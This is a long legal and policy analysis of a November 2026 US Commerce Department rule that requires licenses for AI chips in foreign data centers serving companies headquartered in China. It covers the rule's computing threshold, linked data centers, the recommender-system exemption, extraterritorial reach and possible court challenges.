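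Both bills would leave a way around them. The Beijing company could set up a subsidiary in California, staff it with American citizens, and have them train a model on the chips in Virginia. The subsidiary would not be a foreign person under the House bill. Under the Senate bill it would be a foreign person of concern, but it would not be outside the United States. BIS might argue that the parent was the real user, but neither definition mentions access on someone else's behalf. Because BIS has removed model weights from the Commerce Control List, the subsidiary could generally send the finished model to Beijing without a license.

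The language in the defense bill may do less than either version. Faisal says it targets chips in overseas data centers, where BIS already has a rule. If that description is complete, the bill would strengthen BIS's position in Malaysia but would not change the legal treatment of the Virginia rental.

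## November 2026: A license for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies

BIS's main change in the November 2026 rule was to add § 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced computing items to a data center needs a license if they know the data center will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Selling the computing is still not an export. This approach works well when someone ships new chips, but BIS has a harder legal problem with data centers that already have their chips.

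### How the rule came about

The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* made the plan public in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* summarized that report. It said that the rule would target access through Thailand and Singapore, that the Commerce Department might show it to trade groups as early as September, and that there were doubts about the department's authority to issue such a rule. The department had also met resistance from the industry that year. In March it announced a tiered licensing system for AI chips, then withdrew it just over a week later.

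Officials were therefore working on the rule more than two months before Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12. Dille's description of it as the first policy response to the scandal fits when the rule was released better than why officials began work on it, though the scandal may have sped it up. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said the rule could help the department answer its critics. BIS released the text on Monday, November 16, the day President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, as the Associated Press noted. The rule took effect three days later.

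BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS may have credited them to show that the administration was united, or to distance itself from a rule that others had imposed on it. Treasury Secretary Bessent had just publicly criticized Commerce over Megaspeed, so the two departments were not on good terms.

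Who wrote the rule probably does not affect its validity, because BIS issued it in its own name and other departments often help shape export controls. But it could matter in practice, because the two officials listed as contacts work at BIS and will have to explain wording that their agency apparently did not choose.

### Sending chips to a data center

The new control covers the AI chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, and related products in the ".z" paragraphs, along with their software and technology. As Morrison Foerster notes, it leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090. A company can't escape the control by building American chips into a foreign-made server. Foreign products with little US content are normally not subject to the EAR, but here BIS looks at the chips inside. (Readers of the rule itself will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they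 expect "AI", because BIS was following a presidential order on terminology.)

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, so the control also depends on the foreign direct product rule. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document, but it kept the provision that applies the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips anywhere in the world.

The exporter needs a license if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the data center will provide more than 12 million in aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in a place the rule covers. Unlike the older controls on AI training, the rule does not require the exporter to know of any link to weapons or military intelligence.

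BIS tied the requirement to the data center rather than the individual chip. According to BIS's summary, it applies to items "destined for use in data centers" that will provide such companies with the computing. Read literally, this includes chips that only a Japanese bank will use, if the same data center rents 1,000 other H100s to the Beijing company. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so could keep their other business outside the requirement.

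BIS will review applications case by case. The Beijing company may therefore have a better chance of renting chips abroad than of buying them through its Singapore subsidiary, since BIS presumes that it will deny a license for the purchase. The difference is consistent with Heim and Egan's argument that renting leaves the United States more leverage than selling. BIS can also attach conditions to a license, as it did with supercomputers, such as limits on what the customer runs or a requirement that the operator keep logs. But because BIS presumes neither approval nor denial, an operator cannot tell in advance whether it will be able to keep a contract.

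### When the Chinese customer arrives later

An exporter may believe that a data center will have no Chinese customers, but the operator could sign one a year later. Under BIS's policy statement of May 2025, the operator could argue that it had transferred nothing, because it still owned and ran the chips. But BIS now requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to get a license if the data center starts providing significant computing to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau.

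The legal basis is BIS's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use. BIS has made serving these customers above the threshold an end use that requires a license, so an operator that starts serving them at that level changes the end use of its chips. Morrison Foerster says the requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original export. An operator that bought its chips secondhand from a local company therefore still needs a license.

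The table shows several transactions involving a Japanese operator. Japan is a clearer example than Malaysia because most shipments of these chips to Malaysia now need a license, regardless of who the customers are.

| Date | What happens | Who needs a license under § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | A supplier ships 1,000 H100s after reasonable checks, believing that all the operator's customers are Japanese | Nobody |
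| March 2027 | The operator rents all 1,000 chips to the Beijing company | The operator, before the rental begins |
| April 2027 | The supplier, which has heard about the rental, prepares to ship 50 more chips to the same data center for a Japanese bank | The supplier, on a literal reading |
| May 2027 | The operator sells the original chips to another Japanese company, which will keep the Beijing company as a customer | The operator, as the seller |

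The supplier did nothing wrong in December, and what it learns later does not make that shipment illegal.

The approach is awkward for a cloud whose customers buy different amounts of computing from week to week. If a Chinese company's use rises from just under the threshold to just over it, the operator makes an in-country transfer by accepting one more order, even though no particular chip has changed hands and the extra work may run on machines that were already serving that customer. The wording also leaves it unclear who should apply for the license when one company owns the chips and another operates the data center.

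### Ninety days for existing customers

Some data centers were already serving Chinese companies on this scale when BIS published the rule. Under § 744.24(b)(3), those that want to continue must get a license within 90 days of the effective date (by about February 17, 2027). Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions".

The 90-day provision is for data centers with existing customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

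The provision is unusual because it requires a license even when there is no export, reexport or in-country transfer, which are what a license normally authorizes. Suppose the Malaysian operator has been renting 1,000 H100s to the Beijing company since 2025 and continues to do so. The chips stay in their racks, the operator still runs them, and they do the same work for the same customer, so it is unclear what BIS would be licensing.

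BIS could argue that the operator makes a new transfer whenever the customer renews its contract or moves to different machines. The word "must" also suggests a legal duty. But a company that violates an ordinary license requirement risks a fine, and its managers risk prison if the violation was willful, whereas for these data centers BIS mentions only future export restrictions, which it could impose without proving a violation. This makes (b)(3) closer to an ultimatum than to a license requirement. The operator can apply for a license, drop the customer, or risk its supply of chips.

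Whether continuing without a license is a violation also matters to the operator's suppliers. The EAR generally forbid anyone to service an item if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. If the operator is violating the regulations after February 17, the American company that maintains its servers may have to stop servicing them. If the operator is defying an ultimatum but not violating the regulations, the company can presumably continue until BIS takes some further step.

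The operator must obtain the license within 90 days. Under the EAR, the government generally has up to 90 days to decide on an application, so an operator that applied on the first day might still be waiting at the deadline. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS four weeks to change the provision before the 90 days run out.

### What remains of the 2009 opinion

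The new rule is compatible with BIS's 2009 opinion that computing services are not exports, because it requires a license for sending chips to the data center or changing their use. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position but does not "entirely upend" it. The opinion has lost much of its commercial value for data centers abroad. The Beijing company still needs no license to log in, but the operator may be unable to get chips to serve it without a license.

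The 2009 letter also supports the new rule, because BIS held there that limits on exported computers bind a cloud provider that receives them. The rule greatly extends this principle, from the terms of a particular export to chips in general. Providers in 2009 had received their computers under a license or license exception that limited who could use them, but the Malaysian operator bought its H100s when neither the law nor the seller's paperwork generally limited its choice of commercial customers.

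The opinion still applies in full inside the United States. Although BIS says that the control applies to data centers "wherever located", § 744.24 does not cover delivering a chip from California to Virginia, because that is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. BIS's 2014 position on hosted software also stands.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

An operator that applies for a license under (b)(3) has to tell BIS that it has been serving Chinese companies. If BIS thinks some of those arrangements were already illegal, the application could become evidence against the operator or its suppliers. The rule's statements about past deployments, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable, therefore matter to operators applying now.

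BIS writes in its explanation of the rule that a license is already required to export advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau. If "for" is read broadly, anyone who shipped such chips without a license to a Malaysian data center with a single tenant headquartered in Beijing violated that requirement.

Suppliers can respond that BIS calls § 744.24 a new control, which it would have had much less need for if renting chips to a Chinese company already made them "for" that company. The rule also lets suppliers continue for 90 days while they seek permission, which an agency does not usually allow for an activity that is already illegal. And for 17 years, BIS's published view was that a cloud customer receives computing rather than a computer. These arguments are persuasive for an ordinary cloud with many customers, but weaker for a data center built and equipped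 for one Chinese company, particularly if that company chose the chips or paid for them in advance.

The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement stayed in the published regulations until November 2026, along with its limits on large shipments to countries such as Malaysia. A supplier that sent 5,000 H100s to Malaysia without a license in early 2026 was therefore breaking the rule as printed, though BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The rescission removes the requirement from now on but does not by itself approve past shipments. Suppliers are probably safe on this point because penalizing them for relying on BIS's announcement would be hard to defend, but that safety depends on BIS's choice not to enforce the rule.

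### Could a court strike it down?

Companies usually challenge federal rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to take public comment before acting and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from both provisions. Johnson points out that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies, and that Commerce cited ECRA as its authority to skip prior comment. A company therefore could not get the rule overturned merely by showing that there was no emergency or that BIS had chosen a poor threshold.

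Courts can still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but these are difficult to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a request by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, to suspend its placement on the Entity List. The company argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to list it over human rights abuses. The court found that the company was unlikely to meet the very high standard for such claims.

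The main license requirement would probably survive such a challenge. ECRA covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS has long required licenses for items based on their end use. Senator McCormick's complaint that BIS has no authority over remote access does not apply to this requirement, because BIS is controlling where the chips go and what they are for. The requirement for later changes of use is somewhat more open to challenge, since it treats the start of a service as a transfer of hardware.

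The 90-day provision has the weakest legal basis, but it may be the hardest to challenge in court. An operator that ignored the deadline would suffer no clear injury until BIS restricted a later shipment. BIS could then justify the restriction by citing its general concern about where the chips were going, without relying on (b)(3).

A company would have a better chance to challenge BIS in a penalty case. If BIS tried to fine an operator for taking on a Chinese customer without a license, the operator could argue that it had transferred nothing. It would argue this first before an administrative law judge at the agency, and might later reach a federal court that owed BIS's reading little deference. BIS may prefer to avoid such cases against foreign operators, since it can cut off their supply of chips with much less legal risk.

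## How much computing, for whom and for what purpose: the line drawn in 2026

Most operators would rather avoid the license requirement than fight it in court, so they need to know exactly where it begins. Under the November 2026 rule, the requirement depends mainly on how much computing a data center supplies and to whom. The purpose of the computing matters in only one case, an exemption for software that recommends products and videos.

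### 758 chips

The threshold is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The table shows how many chips fit within it, based on Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity.

| Chip | TPP of each | Most that fit within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Each GPU in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 |
| Each GPU in a GB300 rack | 60,000 | 200 |

A GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs, or 2.88 million TPP, so four racks fall just under the limit. The GB300 has a higher rating because Nvidia made it faster at 4-bit calculations, which are more useful for running models than for training them. It is no faster than the GB200 at 8-bit calculations. A company that rents GB300s for training therefore uses up its allowance 50 percent faster and may not train its models any faster.

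What could a developer train with 758 H100s, the smallest number that needs a license? Each can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second at best. Training runs never reach that speed, and 40 percent of it is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) the total is:

758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. In 90 days, 758 chips provide 1.64 million chip-hours, about 59 percent of that total. They would need just over five months for the whole run. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments.

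V3 was one of the best open models of its day, but it is well behind the best models of late 2026. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. So the 2026 threshold should keep a Chinese developer from training a leading model from scratch in one unlicensed data center.

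The limit restricts the later stages of training less. According to its 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek used 512 H800s to turn V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. Those chips total about 8.1 million TPP, well within the limit.

The threshold separates the known rentals fairly sensibly. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta come to more than 80 million TPP, about seven times the limit. Shenzhen University's $28,000 would buy 14,000 chip-hours at $2 each, enough to run 758 H100s for less than a day, and the university would exceed the limit only if it ran all of them at once.

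### Each customer, or all of them together?

It is unclear whose computing power an operator has to add up. In one sentence of its explanation, BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, but in others it refers to "companies". The law firms also differ, with Wiley using the singular and Morrison Foerster the plural.

Suppose a Japanese operator rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated companies, in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each company has 4.7 million TPP, so nobody needs a license if the limit applies to each customer separately. If it applies to all customers combined, the operator exceeds it, because the total is 14.2 million. The gap between the two readings grows with the size of the operator. Ten such customers with 700 chips each would have 111 million TPP, more than nine times the limit, and would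 still need no license if each were counted separately.

Counting each customer separately fits BIS's purpose better. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, and three unrelated companies will not normally pool their chips to train one. But under that approach, a single developer could place its orders through several subsidiaries, unless BIS added together the orders of companies with the same parent. The word "aggregate" doesn't resolve which approach is right, because in the EAR it refers to adding up chips.

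Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will count all its D:5 and Macau customers together. If it already rents 750 H100s to Chinese companies, it would have to apply for a license or turn away a new Chinese customer that wants ten.

### Linked data centers

The rule also counts computing across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the buildings can be on different continents. A cloud company that rents Chinese customers 40 H100s in each of 20 countries could exceed the limit, with a total of 12.7 million TPP.

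Almost all data centers are connected through the internet, so the important words are "as a unified whole". Data centers that belong to unrelated operators probably don't meet that description, even if a customer connects them itself. The Beijing company could then rent 700 H100s from each of five operators, for a total of 3,500 chips and 55 million TPP, without putting any operator over the limit.

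Using those chips to train a single model would be difficult, since chips in a training run normally exchange results every few seconds. One way around this is DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, in which separate groups of chips work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Running a finished model is much easier to split up, because each group can hold its own copy and serve its own users.

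That may affect what Chinese companies do abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Chinese developers may start training at home and running their models overseas. According to Caijing, many had been doing the opposite.

### Who is behind the customer

A chip rental in Norway shows why BIS looks at where a customer is headquartered. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used the chips in a data center run by Nscale, a British cloud company. The customer on paper was ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, which provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for a US stock listing.

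The chips, the operator and the customer were all outside China, so a rule based on location would not have covered the arrangement. Under the headquarters test, Spring counts as a Chinese customer because its parent is headquartered in Beijing. Its 2,000 chips total 72 million TPP, six times the limit. Nscale would therefore need a license to continue, unless the recommender exemption applies.

The test works only if someone identifies the parent company. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, writes that one of the companies changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. The other is among Nvidia's "preferred partners". An operator that checked only names and addresses could mistake either for an ordinary American customer.

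The test also covers some companies with few ties to the Chinese government. A German carmaker's subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai would seem to count. The test does not cover a Chinese researcher who rents chips for a university in Tokyo.

Companies with some Chinese ownership are harder to classify. Suppose Chinese investors hold 40 percent of a startup that Chinese engineers run from Singapore. If its head office really is in Singapore and no Chinese company is its parent, it falls outside the test. But BIS also expects operators to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed places. An operator therefore has to investigate stakes that may not require a license, partly because such a stake can be a sign that the Singapore office is a front.

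The rule also covers "direct or indirect" access, and computing supplied "to or for" a listed company. If a reseller in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s from a Japanese operator and passes them on to the Beijing company, that company has indirect access. If a contractor in Tokyo trains a model for the Beijing company, the computing is for that company even if none of its staff log in. An operator therefore has to ask about its customers' customers. Without this wording, one extra contract would be enough to avoid the license.

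### Does buying access to a finished model count?

BIS says it wants to prevent the use of advanced chips for the "training or running of advanced SI models". A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s therefore crosses the line whether it uses them to train its own model or to run one it has already finished.

The case is less clear when a company in Beijing pays a foreign provider to answer questions with the provider's own model. The customer doesn't choose the program or control any chips, and it receives only text. BIS's old supercomputer safeguards probably would not have treated this as computational access. But producing the text takes computing power, so "indirect access" fairly describes what the customer gets.

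If such access does count, the next problem is how to measure it. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, and DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. At 10 percent of their top speed, a plausible rate for generating text, 758 H100s could process almost 90 billion tokens a day, an amount very few customers buy.

An operator could instead count every chip that might handle a customer's question. Anyone at a Beijing company who used a chatbot running on 758 H100s would then put the operator over the limit. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, since in 2009 it exempted some shared pools of machines from access limits for a similar reason.

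The most sensible reading is that a shared chatbot does not count but a block of chips reserved for one Chinese company does, even if the provider supplies the model. This is because the company decides how to use the whole block, much as it would if it rented the chips alone. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention hosted models, so a provider with a very large Chinese customer should ask BIS before relying on this reading.

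### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which products, videos or posts each user sees. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance. If Spring used all its chips in Norway to choose TikTok videos, Nscale would not need a license to serve it, even though Spring rents six times the limit.

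The exemption weakens one of the rule's practical advantages. An operator can learn how many chips a customer rents from the contract and who owns the customer from company records, but to apply the exemption it also has to know what the customer is running. ByteDance's engineers could switch the same chips from a recommendation job to training a language model within hours, and an operator that cannot see its customers' work would have to rely on what they told it.

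Mixed use raises another problem. Suppose Spring used 1,700 of its chips for recommendations and 300, totaling 10.8 million TPP, to train a language model. If exempt work is not counted, Nscale is under the limit. If the exemption applies only to customers that run nothing but recommender systems, Nscale needs a license for all 2,000 chips.

Recommender systems are also becoming harder to distinguish technically from language models. In 2024 researchers at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters, built much like a language model. Some newer systems write text about the products they recommend, which makes them partly chatbots.

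The distinction behind BIS's exemption is reasonable for a pure recommender, even though BIS's own list of threats includes "weaponized disinformation" and recommender systems decide which posts spread. In 2024 Congress voted to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, in part because members feared that Beijing could manipulate what users saw. That danger comes from who controls the app. ByteDance could manipulate a feed with older chips too, so requiring licenses for the newest ones would do little about it.

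### Other places to draw the line

The table compares the basis BIS chose for the license requirement with six others it could have chosen. It uses "Chinese" as shorthand for everyone in the listed countries.

| What triggers the license | What it catches | What it misses | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents (the November 2026 rule) | Clusters big enough for serious training | Small clusters used for a long time, and orders split among unrelated operators | Who owns each customer and how many chips it can use |
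| Any access by such companies | Every rental, down to one chip for an afternoon | Customers that hide who they are | Who owns every customer, however small |
| The user's location | People who log in from China | Chinese companies' offices abroad, and disguised connections | Where each user really is |
| Training, but not running, a model | The creation of new models | Finished models used for hacking or surveillance | What programs its customers run |
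| A dangerous purpose | Known weapons and intelligence work | General-purpose models that the army acquires later | What the customer plans to do with the model |
| Total computing used over time | Long training runs on small clusters | Runs split among unrelated operators | How many chip-hours each customer and its affiliates use |
| Share of the operator's revenue | Operators that depend on Chinese customers | Large rentals from large operators | How much each customer pays and who owns it |

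Requiring a license for any access would be the simplest rule to state, but BIS would have to process applications from people who want a single chip. BIS could instead ask for a list of customers, as it does in its H200 policy. *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* notes that exporters must name "any intended" remote users from the countries concerned, so the list covers even the smallest rentals. Such a list would be much less burdensome than a license and would help BIS see when several small rentals belong to one company.

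The distinction between training a model and running it is harder to apply than it looks, because much of the work in some kinds of training is running the model. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 by having it attempt problems and then adjusting it according to how well it did. Several of the dangers BIS lists, including cyber-espionage and disinformation, also come from running models. BIS therefore had good reason to cover both training and running models.

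The strongest alternative is a limit on total computing. A company can rent 757 H100s for a year without a license and use 6.6 million chip-hours, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 twice. If it rents 7,570 for one week, the operator needs a license, even though the company uses only 1.3 million chip-hours, less than half of what it takes to train DeepSeek-V3 once. A limit on total use would treat the two cases more sensibly. Cloud operators already bill by the hour, so they have most of the figures they would need.

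The drawback of a limit on total use is that a customer might reach it in the middle of a training run, and the operator would then have to stop the run or wait for BIS. Under a capacity limit, the operator knows when it signs the contract whether the contract complies. BIS could use both, with a low limit on total use to catch long runs.

The AI Diffusion Rule measured computing by the chips bought each year, not the hours used. According to JD Supra, small buyers had to tell BIS when they reached their annual maximum. Exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. In early 2025, BIS therefore required notice of shipments roughly a quarter the size of the cluster that now triggers a license.

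*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes Nvidia's 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business as a share of revenue. A provider with 100,000 H100s could meet that quota and still rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, 65 times BIS's limit, while a provider that rented all of its 100 chips to Chinese startups would fail it. The quota may reduce Nvidia's political risk, but a quota based on share does little to limit how much computing any one developer can get.

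### Too strict or too loose?

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) argued against restricting remote access four days before BIS released the rule. The SemiAnalysis article addressed the Remote Access Security Act and similar legislation, but most of its points also apply to the rule. Like Heim and Egan, Patel and colleagues argued that renting gives the United States leverage over Chinese developers. They added that American companies earn the profits, that the developers have less reason to switch to Chinese chips, and that American startups benefit from the models and research these developers publish.

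A supporter of the rule could answer that it leaves much of this in place. Chinese companies can still rent up to 757 H100s without a license, and BIS may approve larger rentals case by case. BIS would also learn from license applications who the customers are. Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. If so, the United States has not been watching chips abroad very closely.

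Their point about Chinese chips is harder to answer. If BIS refuses most of the larger applications, Chinese developers will have more reason to buy from domestic manufacturers, and the United States will lose the leverage that renting gave it. Whether this happens depends on how BIS uses its discretion, and nobody can judge that yet because the rule is only a few weeks old.

The early commercial effects look severe. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put loans on hold. But BIS also began requiring licenses for most shipments of these chips to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, whoever the customers are, so these figures cannot show how much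 of the damage comes from the 12 million threshold.

Beijing objects to the whole rule. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the text, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Representative Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but called it only "an important step".

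Someone who thinks the limit is too loose can point to R1, which DeepSeek trained within it, and to the company that rents 700 chips from each of five operators. BIS could lower the limit, for example to the old notification level of 3.2 million TPP, or 202 H100s. DeepSeek would have needed a license for R1 at that level. But the lower limit would also cover far more ordinary businesses, and a developer could still split its order among more operators. Adding up what each Chinese company rents from different operators would address splitting more directly, but BIS would have to collect the information from all of them because no single operator has it.

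## How far US law reaches data centers in other countries

BIS expects a Malaysian operator to observe the 12 million threshold even if it has no American owners or staff and its chips have never been in the United States. BIS has authority over the operator because the chips are subject to the EAR. If the operator used only hardware outside the EAR, it could rent that hardware to anyone in China without US authorization.

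### How a chip from Taiwan comes under the EAR

A chip made in the United States stays subject to the EAR even when one Malaysian company sells it to another.

Most of Nvidia's AI chips, though, come from the Taiwanese factories of TSMC, and a chip does not have US origin merely because Nvidia designed it in California. BIS covers these chips with a foreign direct product rule, which puts items from abroad under the EAR if their makers used specified US technology, software or equipment. BIS has several rules of this kind. The one for advanced chips, § 734.9(h), applies to chips and computers that meet the criteria of 3A090 or 4A090 and pass either of two tests:

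- The item is the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as American programs for designing chips.
- The item comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself the direct product of US technology or software.

TSMC relies on American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, so its AI chips generally meet the second test regardless of who designed them. For example, an AI chip designed by a French startup would be subject to the EAR if TSMC made it.

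Foreign direct product rules also depend on where the item is going. In October 2023, BIS limited § 734.9(h) mainly to chips bound for countries to which exports required a license, or for companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a Malaysian operator could therefore fall outside the EAR. The AI Diffusion Rule extended § 734.9(h) worldwide, and BIS kept this extension in November 2026. Without it, § 744.24 would not have covered many of the shipments it is meant to control.

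BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more foreign direct product rules, one for chipmaking equipment and one for goods going to certain companies on the Entity List. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the result as an expansion of BIS's jurisdiction over items not made in the United States. BIS could leave the usual footnote out of Megaspeed's listing and still cover AI chips because § 734.9(h) applies worldwide.

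The EAR can also cover foreign products that contain American parts. Under BIS's de minimis rule, such a product is generally not subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. Only parts that would need a license for that destination count as controlled. Suppose a South Korean manufacturer puts a $30,000 American-made AI chip into a $150,000 data center machine and ships it to Malaysia. The chip is 20 percent of the machine's value, so the machine could ordinarily be outside the EAR even if the chip alone would need a license.

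Section 744.24 removes the 25 percent allowance if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of a use that the section restricts. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision because BIS looks through the foreign machine to the American chip inside. The firm describes the provision as covering US-origin items, which, read narrowly, would exclude an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan. That gap is probably small, since an AI server usually falls under 4A090 and BIS can apply the foreign direct product rule to the server itself.

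To avoid these rules, an operator would need AI chips made without American design software or factory equipment, and hardly any exist. Using Chinese chips also carries legal risk. In May 2025, BIS warned that Huawei had probably violated the EAR in developing or producing its Ascend chips, and that using them could also be a violation.

### Four data centers

The table shows who needs a license for 1,000 new H100s. The chips exceed the threshold if the operator rents them all to the Beijing company for AI training.

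| Data center | License to deliver the chips, whoever the customers are | License because of the Beijing company |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company in Singapore | No, if the supplier files reports | Yes |
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese-owned operator in Brazil | Yes | Yes |
| Any operator in Virginia | No | No |

Sending advanced chips to Singapore now requires a license, but BIS excludes deliveries to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. This exclusion does not extend to § 744.24, so an American company that can fill a building in Singapore with H100s without a license still needs one to rent 758 of them to a Chinese company.

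The American company can use a Singapore subsidiary without losing the exclusion, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent. However, the subsidiary is not a US person, so the US-person controls on weapons and intelligence work would cover its American staff but not the subsidiary.

The rule is less clear when an American company rents a Malaysian operator's chips instead of bringing its own. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion covers American "ultimate consignees or end users". BIS has traditionally considered a cloud customer to be neither. On that view, the operator's supplier would need a license even if Microsoft were the only tenant. That would be odd, since BIS now treats a Chinese tenant as a reason to require a license.

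The destination and the Chinese customer each trigger a license requirement for the Malaysian operator's supplier. BIS says it will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, but its summary of the rule doesn't include a review policy for the five countries.

Even if all the operator's customers are Malaysian, the destination requirement lets BIS attach conditions to a license, such as customer lists and inspections. An operator that already has its chips can keep running them for Malaysian customers, but selling the chips to another Malaysian company would be an in-country transfer, which requires a license.

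A Chinese-owned operator in Brazil already needed a license under the headquarters test, which BIS presumes it will deny. The November 2026 rule adds one requirement based on destination and another based on how the chips are used. The exemption for recommender systems applies only to the use-based requirement. ByteDance could rent chips from a Brazilian operator to choose TikTok videos without triggering § 744.24, but it would need a license to buy the same chips for that purpose, and BIS would probably refuse.

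In May 2026 BIS said that bona fide data center operators could keep using chips they already had. But if an operator's parent is in Beijing, the operator is itself a company the new rule covers, and its data center is supplying it with computing. The 90-day deadline may therefore apply to that operator too.

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, although BIS's wording is inconsistent. BIS refers to "overseas data centers" and "foreign data centers", but also to data centers "wherever located". Only someone who exports, reexports or transfers a chip needs a license. Bringing a chip from Taiwan to a data center in Virginia is an import. Replacing an American customer there with a Beijing company is not an in-country transfer, which must take place within a foreign country.

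The Virginia rental is outside the rule, unless Congress passes a bill covering what the Institute for Security and Technology calls "U.S.-hosted compute". One sentence in BIS's explanation suggests otherwise. There, BIS writes that "any data center" already serving such companies above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, without limiting this to data centers abroad. But the only penalty BIS mentions is future export restrictions, which would not apply to deliveries within the United States because those are not exports. BIS's press release also describes the target as arrangements "involving data centers in third countries".

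Chips in Virginia might count toward the threshold for a data center abroad. Suppose an American operator rents the Beijing company 500 H100s in Virginia and 300 in Singapore, and runs the two sites as one linked system. The 800 chips provide 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold, although neither site does alone. Because BIS wrote "wherever located", it could argue that new chips for the Singapore site need a license.

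### Why these five countries?

BIS says Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up somewhere they are not allowed. A few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for either description.

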